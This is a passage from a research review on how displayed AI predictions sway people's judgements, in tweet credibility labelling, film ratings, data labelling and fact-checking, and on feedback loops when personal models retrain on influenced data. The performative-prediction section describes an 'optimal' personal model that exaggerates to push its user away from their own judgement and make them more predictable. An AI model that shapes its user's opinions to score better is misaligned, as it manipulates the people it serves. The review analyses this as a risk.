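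Participants with a personal misinformation model didn't learn which tweets were true either, but they could compare each prediction with their own opinion. By that standard the model was wrong about a third of the time, so it was more like the adviser that was right half the time than the one that was always right. This makes a steady rise in trust less likely. But participants who deferred to the model would have seen fewer disagreements as a result, and most participants thought it was improving.

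Some evidence suggests that familiarity alone makes people more receptive. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models over repeated sessions, found that participants became more likely to say they would accept and act on an AI's suggestions. Those who used a model with a memory of them were also slightly more likely than a control group to accept plausible suggestions (d = 0.17). However, stated intentions are weak evidence of behaviour, and the study tested conversational assistants, not labels beside tweets. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites work by Lu and Yin showing that people who get little feedback on a model's performance fall back on rules of thumb, which can lead to too much reliance or too little. Even the direction of change is therefore hard to predict.

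### Visible predictions always came last

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues considered randomising the order of the hidden and visible feeds but thought it would seem odd to ask people for more unaided judgements after they saw the AI's predictions. As a result, the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing predictions from the effect of being further into an hour-long task.

Agreement may have grown because participants were tired. By the third feed, they had judged 52 tweets and written at least six explanations, and some may have accepted the label on screen to save effort. This would count as reliance and might well increase towards the end of the feed, but it would have little to do with the model's improvement or the user's growing trust, and a rested user might not show it. Tired people may also answer carelessly, which would reduce agreement by making their judgements harder to predict.

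The researchers were more concerned that participants might become more consistent. Someone who has read several tweets about masks may settle on a view and apply it to the rest. The visible model would then have learned from cleaner data, and had more predictable judgements to match, than the hidden one. They expected most of this settling to happen during the seeding feed, which included several tweets on each subtopic, but did not test this.

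If people become more consistent in their answers, the gap could widen without any influence from the AI, even among the seeding versions. Suppose people have a settled view of each tweet but answer against it with probability n₂ in the second feed and n₃ in the third, where n₃ is lower than n₂. If a version of the model predicts the settled view with probability m, the difference in agreement between the feeds is (n₂ − n₃)(2m − 1). This difference grows as the model learns and m rises, much as the earlier formula grows with q.

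But consistency would have to improve a great deal to explain the whole effect. If m is 0.8, people would have to answer against their settled view 24% of the time in the second feed and only 9% of the time in the third. Such a large drop seems unlikely, because they had already judged 26 tweets on the same subject before the second feed began. Greater consistency also doesn't explain why participants' reasoned judgements in the visible condition matched the predictions less often than their other judgements did. If agreement had risen because people's views had settled, their most considered judgements should have been among the easiest to predict. A smaller gain in consistency is still plausible, and would mean the true switch rate was below 0.26.

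People's standards can also change over time without becoming more consistent. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average rating of overall quality rose by 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, which could easily be chance (p = 0.12). Individual ratings moved much more, with a reliability coefficient of 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings. A person's rating had to change by about 4.4 points before it could confidently count as a real change of opinion.

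Zhang and colleagues then adjusted an AI system to match the first set of ratings and used it to choose new ideas for the same people. The adjustment brought the system closer to the first ratings, but its apparent gains disappeared once the researchers corrected for drift. This suggests that a personal model cannot reliably predict answers that its user would not reliably repeat.

However, drift is unlikely to have caused the widening gap in the tweet experiment. Judging a tweet is simpler than assessing a research idea, and participants' standards had only an hour to drift, compared with three weeks. If their standards did move steadily away from the ones they applied to the seeding feed, a model trained on that feed would have matched their judgements less well on the third feed than on the second. This would have lowered agreement in the visible condition and hidden some of the AI's influence.

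### The remaining errors may be easier to accept

The switch rate can rise even if nobody becomes more trusting. In the hidden condition, the model was more often wrong on tweets that people were unsure about. If it first learns to predict firm opinions, a growing share of its errors will be on those tweets, where people may switch more easily. In Jones and colleagues' data, advisers were less persuasive when participants had been more confident in their first answer.

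Suppose a model mispredicts 40 of a user's 100 judgements, 20 firm and 20 doubtful. The user switches on 10% of the firm ones and 40% of the doubtful ones, which makes ten switches, a rate of 25%. The model then improves and mispredicts only ten firm judgements and the same 20 doubtful ones. The user now switches nine times out of 30, a rate of 30%, even though they treat each kind of tweet as before.

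In this example, the gap still narrows, from ten percentage points to nine, but the odds ratio, which the researchers used, rises from 1.56 to 1.61. Growth in the switch rate alone would therefore not prove that people's attitude to the AI had changed. An analysis would also have to allow for their confidence. The researchers recorded it for every judgement, but in the visible condition they did so when the prediction was already on screen.

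### Swayed labels, a shrinking test set and repeated scoring

The visible model retrained on judgements that its own predictions had influenced, which could have made some of its errors persist. But only about two or three of the model's final 52 labels per person, net, can have been influenced this way. Influenced labels also can't explain why the gap widened during seeding, when both models were learning from the same uninfluenced judgements. They might have mattered more if the experiment had lasted for weeks.

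Because the test set shrinks, the early versions are scored on all 26 tweets in a feed and the last ones only on the few still unjudged. The tweets were in random order and the set shrank in the same way for both models, so this shouldn't create a gap on its own. But late iterations are scored only on late judgements. If people were more tired, or more practised, at the end of the visible feed, the difference would appear in the regression as an effect of the model's iteration.

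Participants also reached different numbers of iterations. A first model needed four "inaccurate" labels, so people who believed most of the early tweets got one later. The highest iteration numbers therefore over-represent people who rejected many tweets from the start. Both of a participant's models share the same starting point, which limits this bias, but the gap at high iterations may still partly reflect how easily those people were swayed.

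Finally, the 22,263 pairs contain only 2,600 distinct judgements, each scored between eight and nine times on average. A tweet near the end of a feed counts more than one near the beginning, because more versions of the model made a prediction about it before the participant reached it. One switch late in the visible feed might appear in the data 11 times.

The regression allowed for differences between participants and between tweets, but not for repeated use of the same participant's judgement of the same tweet. It treated these repeats as more independent than they were, so its confidence intervals are probably too narrow. This makes the size of the widening less certain, but does not explain why the gap widened. The problem matters most for the seeding analysis, where the evidence for widening was already borderline.

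### Scoring each judgement once

A better test would use only the prediction that was current when the participant made each judgement, and check whether the gap changes with the tweet's position in the feed. For the visible model, the participant saw this prediction, so q is always 1 and retrospective scoring can't contribute to the result. Each judgement also counts only once. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues already assembled these 2,600 pairs for their overall comparison, so this analysis would not require a new experiment, but they do not report it.

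If the switch rate is constant, the gap should shrink a little between the first tweet and the twenty-sixth as the model improves. If people become more reliant, the gap should shrink less, or widen. Comparing the results with and without an adjustment for confidence would help show whether the model's remaining errors had become easier to accept. Because the order of the conditions is fixed, a widening gap could still come from tiredness.

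The sample may be too small to give a clear answer. Splitting each feed in half leaves 650 judgements per half in each condition. By a rough calculation, the gap would have to grow by about seven percentage points between halves to be distinguishable from chance. Since the gap averages nine points, it would have to rise from roughly 5.6 to 12.6. If *a* stayed the same, the switch rate would have to more than double within 26 tweets, from about 16% to 37%. A smaller increase could easily go undetected, so a null result would not show that reliance had stayed constant.

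## Does showing a prediction make people over-rely on it in other tasks?

The tweet experiment was small, the condition with hidden predictions always came first, and the published results don't include whether anyone's judgements were true. Researchers working on other tasks have avoided some of these problems. In recommender systems, they have altered the predictions that people see, and in labelling and fact-checking, they have recorded when the AI was right. Their results show that a visible prediction can change people's judgements, but differ on whether people follow predictions too much or too little.

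### Altered predictions in recommender systems

A recommender system predicts how much a user will like something, such as a film. Like a personal misinformation model, it predicts the user's own opinion, though it often also learns from other people's ratings.

Cosley and colleagues (2003), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, asked users of MovieLens, a film recommendation website, to re-rate films. The site showed a prediction equal to the user's earlier rating for some films, a prediction one star higher or lower for others, and no prediction for the rest. The new ratings tended to move towards the displayed prediction. Users did seem to notice poor predictions, because they were less satisfied with a system that showed them altered ones.

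Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) ran three laboratory experiments for *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* In one, participants watched a television programme and rated it after seeing a made-up number that they took to be a recommender system's prediction. People who saw a high number gave higher ratings than people who saw a low one, even though they had all just watched the programme and could judge it for themselves. In another experiment, the researchers raised or lowered a system's real predictions about jokes by various amounts, and participants' ratings shifted roughly in proportion.

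Psychologists call this anchoring, where a displayed value pulls a later judgement towards it even when the value is uninformative. But Adomavicius and colleagues found that the effect also depended on how reliable participants believed the system to be, so seeing a number doesn't fully explain it. Some participants may have reasoned that if a system had a good record, its predictions were probably somewhat informative about their taste.

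### Why altering a prediction is a better test

Agreement says little about influence, because an accurate prediction would match the user's rating anyway. Altering the prediction at random gets round the problem.

Suppose a user's submitted rating r is a weighted average of the rating they would have given unaided, u, and the number on the screen. That number is the system's real prediction p plus an alteration d:

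r = (1 − w)u + w(p + d)

The weight w measures how much the displayed prediction influences the user's rating. At w = 0 the user ignores the prediction, and at w = 1 they copy it. Suppose a researcher randomly adds one star to half of the predictions and subtracts one star from the other half. Before the change, the two halves will have the same u and the same p on average, so their average ratings should differ by 2w. If the averages are 3.7 and 3.3 stars, w is 0.2, and each extra star displayed raises the rating by 0.2 stars. To estimate w, the researcher doesn't need to know how accurate the system is or what users would have said unaided.

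Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that agreement with the predictions was 65.6% when they were hidden and 74.7% when they were visible. Attributing this difference to showing the predictions assumes that nothing else affecting agreement differed between the two feeds. They could have avoided this assumption by reversing some of the displayed labels at random. Some participants would have seen a tweet labelled "accurate" and others the same tweet labelled "inaccurate", and the difference in how many marked it accurate would have been the effect of the label.

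Altered predictions differ from the mistakes a real system would make. If a tweet is easy to label, a reversed label looks like a blunder, so people may dismiss it. A personal model's real errors occur more often on tweets its user is unsure about, where a label may be more persuasive. Experiments with random alterations could therefore underestimate the influence of real errors.

A shift in ratings also doesn't prove that anyone's taste has changed. Someone may find a joke as funny as before but report 3.5 stars instead of 3. Researchers can't independently check which rating of a film or joke is right, but in tasks with a correct answer they can separate helpful influence from harmful influence.

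### Accepting good suggestions and missing bad ones

People who label data for training AI systems often start from a label that a model has suggested. They can go wrong in two ways, which Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, define as follows:

undercorrection = wrong suggestions accepted ÷ all wrong suggestions

overcorrection = correct suggestions rejected ÷ all correct suggestions

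Undercorrection is the figure that bears on over-reliance. A labeller's overall accuracy mixes the two and can hide a large change in either.

*Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling* (Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment from before the era of chat assistants, in which 54 crowd workers sorted 79 customer enquiries to a phone company into 21 categories. One group worked without a model. The other two saw the five categories a model rated most probable, ranked and shown with its confidence in each, and could open the full list if none fitted. One of these groups had a weak model and the other a stronger one trained on more data.

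Workers got 72% of the categories right on their own, 79% with the weak model and 78% with the strong one. Only the improvement with the weak model was statistically significant. Desmond and colleagues concluded that the workers had not over-relied on the suggestions, but their data on how often workers chose the model's top suggestion when it was wrong complicates that conclusion. The table gives their figures and two rows estimated from them.

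| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| **Top suggestion correct** | 44% | 59% |
| **Correct top suggestions accepted (estimated)** | 88% | 90% |
| **Wrong top suggestions accepted** | 11% | 26% |
| **Wrong top suggestions accepted, per 100 enquiries (estimated)** | 6 | 11 |
| **Workers' final accuracy** | 79% | 78% |

Workers accepted nearly all correct suggestions from either model. But they accepted wrong ones more than twice as often from the strong model, so more of its mistakes ended up in the data even though it made fewer. This may be why a better model did not produce better labels.

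Desmond and colleagues suspect that the weak model made people wary because it was often wrong with high stated confidence. The strong model's errors may also have been more plausible, if training had removed the silly ones and left the confusing cases. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and with only 17 or 18 people in each assisted group, the difference is uncertain. Some workers would have chosen the same wrong category without help, so the 26% doesn't measure how often people switched to the model's answer.

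Beck and colleagues asked a far larger sample of 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures for companies. Each screen showed a table from a company report, a figure "according to the AI", and the question "Is this correct?" The researchers wrote the figures themselves but presented them as extracted from the reports by an AI. They scored answers on the last seven of the ten tables, where four of the suggested figures were wrong.

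The share of errors participants caught depended largely on the kind of error. They caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions, but only 31% of mistakes they could see only by applying the reporting rules. Those rules were difficult, and participants might have made many of the same mistakes alone. No group worked without suggestions, so the 31% is not clear evidence of blind trust in the AI.

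The experiment gives better evidence about when people accept a suggestion. Beck and colleagues randomly required some participants to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These participants made fewer corrections and let more errors through. But they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher in a simple comparison (68% against 66%) and no different in a regression that controlled for personal characteristics.

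This is some evidence that people accept suggestions to save effort. It fits with automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of searching and checking for oneself. In the tweet experiment, however, disagreeing with the AI took no more work than agreeing, so this incentive was absent.

Beck and colleagues also varied whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, but this made no meaningful difference to how participants treated the next seven. Participants' general attitudes mattered more. Among those who had completed a survey a week earlier, people with a favourable view of AI and automation missed more errors. The study didn't assign attitudes at random, so it can't show that they caused the misses, but the pattern suggests that averages may hide large differences between users.

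Labelling is more like rating tweets or films when there is no single correct label. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) studied such tasks in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, collecting more than 7,000 annotations from 410 annotators, some of whom saw suggestions from a large language model. Annotators who saw suggestions often adopted them, which changed the overall distribution of labels. They worked no faster than the others but felt more confident, whereas the tweet experiment found no significant effect on confidence.

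Schroeder and colleagues also found that language models appeared to perform better when scored against labels people had produced with a model's help than against unassisted labels, which makes assisted labels a problem for evaluation.

### Fact-checking with different displays

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested which parts of an AI's output mislead people. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked crowd workers to check sentences written by Gemini, Google's chat assistant. For each sentence, a separate AI system had already searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and reached a judgement of "accurate" or "inaccurate". The researchers could show or hide each of these parts.

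The researchers ran ten versions of the task, each with a different group of about 72 people. One group worked without assistance. The main analysis covers the 280 sentences on which the AI had the lowest confidence. The AI was right about only 60.5% of them, while unaided participants were right 67.3% of the time. People therefore had good reason to be careful, and the researchers told them several times that the AI's output could be misleading.

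Most displays had no significant effect on overall accuracy. When participants saw the evidence, reasoning and judgement together, they were right 69.8% of the time, which is not reliably different from 67.3%. But when Jain and colleagues split the results by whether the AI was right, they found two large, opposite effects that had nearly cancelled out in the overall figure.

When the AI was right, this display raised participants' accuracy from 71.3% to 86%. When the AI was wrong, it cut the odds of a correct answer by about half (odds ratio 0.46, p < 0.001). Judging by the published averages, accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong fell from 61.5% to roughly 45%. Also showing the AI's confidence did not prevent this drop (odds ratio 0.53, p < 0.001).

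These figures allow a rough estimate of the switch rate. On sentences the AI got wrong, participants answered 61.5% correctly without help. If that fell to 45% with help, they gave up about 27% of the correct answers they would otherwise have submitted (16.5/61.5). On sentences the AI got right, their error rate fell from 28.7% to 14%, so they gave up about half of their wrong answers. Participants could evidently tell good advice from bad to some extent, but bad advice still misled them.

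The tweet experiment showed participants a label without reasons. The closest match here is the group that saw only the AI's overall judgement. That group did worse than the unaided group on the AI's errors, but the difference was not significant. It was significant for participants who saw the judgement with a confidence score (odds ratio 0.70, p = 0.042).

A label may mislead people even without a confidence score beside it. The displays without a significant effect included a label alone and reasoning without a judgement. The largest decline among them was almost as large as a significant one (odds ratio 0.71), and the experiment may have had too few people to detect it. The experiment provides good evidence that a judgement with supporting reasons can mislead people, and weaker evidence about a judgement alone.

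Participants who saw only the search results and selected evidence did better when the AI was right (79.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0%). The harm appeared when participants could see the AI's conclusion along with something that made it more persuasive, so it does not come from AI assistance in general.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to a wider range of problems, covering science, logic, reading long texts, looking up facts and spotting deceptive behaviour by AI systems. Crowd workers answered either alone or after seeing the two most likely answers according to the language model GPT-5-mini, each with a brief explanation. The comparison used 122 questions on which the model had low confidence, of which it got 46 right and 76 wrong.

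Seeing the two answers raised participants' accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model got right (p = 0.006). On the questions it got wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.213). The table compares these results with the two clearest from Jain and colleagues.

| Display | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
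|---|---|---|
| **Evidence, reasoning and judgement (Jain and colleagues)** | 71.3% → 86% | 61.5% → about 45% (estimated) |
| **Search results and evidence only (Jain and colleagues)** | 71.3% → 79.3% | 61.5% → 64.0% (not significant) |
| **Top two answers with explanations (Xu and colleagues)** | 43.5% → 60.9% | 19.3% → 24.6% (not significant) |

Xu and colleagues interpret their result as over-reliance because the suggestions helped only when the model was right. They add that participants adopted a suggestion in 61% of the cases where the model was wrong. Those who adopted one were right 22.0% of the time, compared with 28.9% for those who rejected the suggestions.

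This evidence of over-reliance is weaker than it sounds. Over-reliance should make people do worse than they would alone, and they did not. The confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 2.2 points to a rise of 12.7, so a large average loss is unlikely. The 61% also doesn't measure how many people switched, because unaided participants already got about 80% of these questions wrong, and many may have arrived at the same wrong answer as the model. The comparison between 22.0% and 28.9% is unreliable too, because participants chose when to reject a suggestion and may have done so mostly on questions they knew something about.

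The claim that suggestions helped more when the model was right is uncertain. The two gains differ by about 12 points, but judging roughly from their confidence intervals, a difference that large could be due to chance.

Some participants probably did follow bad suggestions. On 15 of a wider set of 191 low-confidence questions, both suggestions were wrong, and most assisted participants answered incorrectly while most unaided participants answered correctly. Some of these were tedious problems, such as long logical expressions, where people may have accepted a suggestion to avoid the work. On 18 other questions, most assisted participants answered correctly even though both suggestions were wrong. Each question had only about three answers per condition, so a majority could change by chance.

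### When people follow predictions too little

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. They paid participants to classify statements as true or false and found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight.

Their AI, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, gave a probability that each statement was true. The researchers calibrated these probabilities, which means that about 90% of the statements rated at 90% really were true. Someone who always sided with the AI on those statements would be right nine times out of ten. In general, if x is the displayed probability, a person who simply follows the AI will be right with probability

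max(x, 1 − x)

The researchers compared this with V(x), the share of statements people classified correctly after seeing x. When x was close to 0 or 1, V(x) was significantly lower, which means people were overruling confident predictions they would have done better to accept.

Agarwal and colleagues find that participants weighted the AI's predictions roughly correctly but were overconfident in their own information.

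For example, suppose the AI gives a statement an 80% chance of being true, which is odds of four to one in favour. A participant has read something that, properly weighed, is evidence of two to one against the statement. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the combined odds are two to one in favour, and the participant should answer "true". An overconfident participant treats their own evidence as six to one against. Even if they give the AI's prediction its full weight, their combined odds are three to two against, so they answer "false".

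Participants also put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. Agarwal and colleagues found that this made people's own information only slightly less reliable, although researchers often worry that people will stop looking for information of their own and that this will cancel out the benefit of accurate advice. People in the experiment were better off seeing the AI's full assessment than a vaguer version of it.

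### How both can be true

People can give advice too little weight overall and still adopt many of its errors. For example, an AI might be right about 80 of 100 statements, while a person working alone would be right about 75. After seeing the AI's answers, the person might switch in 40% of the cases where they would have disagreed.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Would have agreed with the AI anyway** | 60 | 5 |
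| **Would have disagreed, and switches** | 8 | 6 |
| **Would have disagreed, and does not switch** | 12 | 9 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 |

This person finishes with 77 correct answers (60 and 8 in the first column, and 9 in the second). That is two more than before they saw the predictions, but they would have got 80 by always following them, so on average they should have listened to the AI more. They also changed six correct answers to wrong ones, which would look like over-reliance if those were the only cases counted.

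Both descriptions are accurate. The case-by-case count records whether the AI misled the person on particular items, while Agarwal and colleagues ask whether a different general policy would have produced more correct answers. Guo and colleagues also define over-reliance in terms of the policy, so this person would not count as over-relying under their definition. Real decisions show a similar mixture. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues combined, people rejected most of the correct advice that contradicted them but still accepted about a fifth of the wrong advice.

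The fact-checking experiments also tested different kinds of predictions. Agarwal and colleagues found that participants under-responded most clearly when the AI had high confidence and was usually right. Jain and colleagues selected sentences on which their AI had low confidence and was less accurate than the participants. Always following the AI on those sentences would have reduced accuracy, so it took far less deference to cause harm than in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment.

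Reduced effort can lead the same person to both over-rely and under-rely on predictions. Someone who sees a confident prediction may spend less time checking the statement and so miss evidence that the prediction is wrong. On another statement, the same person may trust a vague memory over a prediction that is very likely to be right.

How much weight people should give the AI also depends on how much they know. Jain and colleagues repeated part of their experiment after their pool of participants had gained more practice. Unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. A display that combined evidence, reasoning, judgement and confidence now significantly reduced overall accuracy on the low-confidence sentences (p = 0.004), though it had made no significant difference before. People should give the AI more weight as it improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimate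 that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, replaced GPT-4o in their task, the best combination of people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

If the standard for a personal model is the user's own unaided judgement, the best switch rate is zero, so people can't follow the model too little. The switch rate in the tweet experiment, which is roughly estimated at 26%, might be too low for someone checking facts with an accurate AI, but it is too high for someone teaching a model their own opinions.

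## What happens when a model retrains on judgements it has influenced?

A simple calculation suggests that when a personal model retrains on ratings its own predictions have swayed, its mistakes normally fade, even though each one helps to produce the data that confirms it. It also suggests that the user's opinion can shift while the mistakes are fading.

### A model in two equations

Suppose Ruth rates the credibility of a certain kind of post from 0 to 100. Let y be her unaided opinion, m the filter's prediction, and s the weight she gives to the prediction on screen. She submits the rating

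r = (1 − s)y + s·m

and the filter's next prediction equals that rating:

next m = r

The weight s plays the same role as w did for altered film ratings. In a task with two labels, it can also represent how often the user switches to the model's label. If Ruth would reject a post (0), the filter predicts "credible" (1), and she switches 26% of the time, her average label is 0.26, as the first equation gives. The switch rate of 0.26 implied by the tweet experiment can therefore be used as a value for s.

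If Ruth's opinion stays fixed, subtracting y from both sides of the second equation shows what happens to the filter's error:

next m − y = s(m − y)

Each round of rating and retraining multiplies the error by s. If the filter starts 60 points out and s is 0.26, the error falls to about 16 points, then 4, then 1. If s is 0.9, the error falls to 54, then 49, then 44, and takes 22 rounds to drop below a tenth of its original size. Influence slows the correction, but stops it only if Ruth copies the prediction exactly (s = 1).

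### When the user's opinion moves too

Ruth may also change her mind. Let her unaided opinion move a fraction λ of the way towards the prediction in each round:

next y = y + λ(m − y)

The gap between prediction and opinion, m − y, is now multiplied by s − λ in each round. Her opinion moves by λ times the gap each time, so its total movement, as a share of the original gap, is

λ[1 + (s − λ) + (s − λ)² + …] = λ / (1 − s + λ)

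Ruth's opinion ends up this fraction of the way from where it started to the filter's first prediction. With λ = 0.05 and s = 0.26, the fraction is 0.05/0.79, or about 6%. With the same λ and s = 0.9, it is 0.05/0.15, or one third. The table shows both cases, starting from an opinion of 20 and a first prediction of 80.

| Round | Opinion (s = 0.26) | Prediction (s = 0.26) | Opinion (s = 0.9) | Prediction (s = 0.9) |
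|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 20.0 | 80.0 | 20.0 | 80.0 |
| **2** | 23.0 | 35.6 | 23.0 | 74.0 |
| **3** | 23.6 | 26.3 | 25.6 | 68.9 |
| **10** | 23.8 | 23.8 | 35.4 | 49.3 |
| **Eventually** | 23.8 | 23.8 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

Ruth moves by the same three points after the first round in both cases. The cases differ in later rounds because a higher s keeps the wrong prediction on her screen for longer.

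Both cases also end in perfect agreement, so agreement alone does not show that Ruth moved 4 points in one and 20 in the other. When s is high, the ratings are misleading from the first round. She submits 74 against a prediction of 80, so the filter appears to be 6 points out when it is 60 points from her real opinion.

### What the equations leave out

The two equations are an illustration and not a fitted model. The value of λ is a guess, and several of the simplifications matter.

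One assumption is that the filter forgets all earlier ratings. A real filter usually keeps them, so each retraining moves the prediction only a fraction k of the way towards the latest rating. The user then ends up λ/(k(1 − s) + λ) of the way to the first prediction. In the tweet experiment, each retraining in the visible condition added four labels to between 26 and 48 existing ones, so k was very roughly 0.1. With that value, λ = 0.05 and s = 0.26, the user moves 40% of the way instead of 6%. A model that learns slowly gives its user more time to move, so how fast the model learns can matter as much as the weight of the display.

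The equations also assume that the model reproduces the average of the labels it receives. Many classifiers instead output whichever label is more common, and for these any switch rate above one half makes a mistake permanent. Suppose Ruth would reject every post in some group and the filter labels them all "credible". If she switches to the filter's answer on 26% of them, 74% of her labels are still "not credible", and the classifier corrects itself in one step. If she switches on 90%, most of her labels are "credible" and the error never goes away.

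*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) reports a related result for models whose outputs become part of their future training data. Retraining can make such a model more useful but also amplify its biases. The loop remains stable if the model is consistently calibrated, meaning roughly that its outputs contain each label in the same proportion as its training data. In experiments on images and language, models that behaved as if they were sampling from the data were often better calibrated and more stable. Trained on Ruth's labels, which split 74% to 26%, such a model would output both labels in about those proportions instead of always choosing the more common one.

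Random variation in Ruth's ratings would also affect her opinion. A careless rating shifts the filter's next prediction, which shifts her opinion a little, and nothing in the equations pulls her opinion back to where it started. With s = 0.26 and λ = 0.05, about 6% of each rating error remains in her opinion. Over many rounds, her opinion and the filter's predictions would stay close to each other but drift away from her original view. In reality, friends, news and experience would probably pull her back.

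Real models learn from many items at once. A swayed rating on one post can alter predictions for similar posts that Ruth hasn't seen, but so can a correction. A model may also affect which items its user rates. Schmit and Riquelme (2018), in *Human Interaction with Recommendation Systems*, study a theoretical system that shows each new user a score for every item, based on earlier users' ratings. People combine the scores with their own tastes, choose one item and rate it honestly. The top-ranked item attracts many people who don't especially like it, while people choose a low-ranked one only if they love it. This lowers the top item's average rating relative to the others, and under fairly weak conditions the scores keep misleading a constant share of users, however much data the system collects. The system pools many people's ratings, but a personal filter could have the same problem. If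 it hides posts it predicts Ruth will reject, she can't correct its mistakes.

Finally, s may change over time. As the prediction and the opinion converge, the user sees fewer disagreements and may trust the model more. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) models a version of this, in which home sellers and buyers consult a predicted price and the resulting sale price enters the training data. In this setting, the algorithm's stated confidence and people's reliance on it reinforce each other, and sale prices can drift from a home's true value until they are entirely random. This result is theoretical, and the available data could be used to check only the paper's starting assumptions, not the long-run drift.

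### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of loops like this in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Training a model ordinarily means finding the parameters θ that give the smallest average error, or loss, on a fixed distribution of data. In performative prediction, the data depends on the model in use. Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Retraining means repeatedly collecting data from the current D(θ), finding the parameters that fit it best, and deploying them. A model is performatively stable if retraining on data collected while it is deployed returns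 the same model.

They prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how far the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit, γ measures how strongly the loss curves around its minimum, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1 when the condition holds.

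The first two equations are a special case. When m changes by one point, Ruth's rating changes by s points, so ε = s. If the filter minimises squared error, γ and β are both 2, and the condition becomes s < 1. The theorem gives the same convergence rate as before, a factor of s per round.

Retraining may never settle if any of the theorem's conditions fails. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower. A user who always contradicted their filter would behave this way, so the filter's prediction would switch between 1 and 0 at each retraining, forever.

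Even when retraining converges, the stable model may not be good. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose odds depend partly on the forecast, and a similar example applies to Ruth. Suppose she would accept 70% of posts of a certain kind without help. A prediction of 50% has no effect on her, and every ten percentage points above that raises her acceptance rate by two percentage points.

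If a filter starts by predicting that Ruth will accept 70% of these posts, she accepts 74%. After retraining, it predicts 74%, and she accepts 74.8%. The prediction settles at 75%, which exactly matches her acceptance rate. But Ruth now accepts five percentage points more of these posts than she would have alone, and further retraining won't reveal this increase.

Here, even a correct prediction pushes her further, as if she were treating it as new evidence when it only repeats her own past ratings. In the two-equation model, a prediction that matched her opinion had no effect, and the filter ended up at her unaided opinion if that opinion was fixed. It is unclear whether people treat a personal model's agreement as new evidence. In the tweet experiment, seeing that the model agreed had no significant effect on participants' confidence.

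A stable model may not have the smallest error. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss on the data it produces. In Ruth's case, the performatively optimal model predicts that she will accept 83.3%. She then accepts 76.7%, so the prediction is too high, but her answers have become more uniform and so easier to predict. The average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model.

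The optimal model therefore scores better by exaggerating. That may be acceptable when the aim is only to make accurate forecasts, but for a personal model it means pushing the user away from their own judgement to make them more predictable. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when the loss is well behaved and predictions have little influence. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the two can be far apart in general, and they develop methods for finding the optimal model directly. A company that applied such a method to a personal model would need to measure success by something other than agreement with the user's submitted ratings.

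The original theory also assumes that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data. Under this assumption, a prediction can sway Ruth while it is on her screen but can't permanently change her mind, so the theory covers the model with a fixed opinion but not the one with λ. Researchers have since studied "stateful" versions, in which earlier deployments can affect the data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, cites several.

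### Hidden feedback loops and error amplification

Developers may not know that their system is in a feedback loop. *Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems* (Khritankov, 2021) illustrates the problem with a simulated system that predicts house prices. People consult the predictions when they agree a price, and the sale then becomes training data, so the system learns partly from its own output.

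According to *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024), a positive feedback loop occurs when people use the predictions often and follow them closely. The weight s in the two-equation model combines both. If Ruth looks at the prediction for half of her posts and gives it a weight of 0.5 when she does, s averages 0.25.

Veprikov and colleagues treat each round of training, prediction and data collection as a step that turns one probability distribution into another. They apply this to the model's residuals, the differences between the recorded outcomes and the predictions. They prove conditions under which the residuals shrink to zero, which they call a positive feedback loop, and conditions under which the residuals spread out without limit, which they call error amplification. Their experiments on two synthetic data sets matched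 the theory.

Shrinking residuals are normally a sign that a model is learning, but in a loop they can also mean that people are following it.

Growing errors are the greater concern in medicine, where a model's mistakes can enter patients' records. Adam, Chang and colleagues note in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020) that when clinicians change their decisions because of an imperfect model, they change the data on which future versions will train. Adam, Chang and colleagues warn in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022) that updating a model to keep it accurate can make its errors worse unless developers take steps to prevent this. Veprikov and colleagues summarise the result as a decline in the model's quality over time, caused by its earlier prediction errors.

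This seems to contradict the two-equation model, in which errors shrink. The equations assume, however, that training itself adds no errors. Suppose that every retraining adds the same error e, perhaps because the model has a constant tendency to overestimate how credible posts are:

next m = r + e

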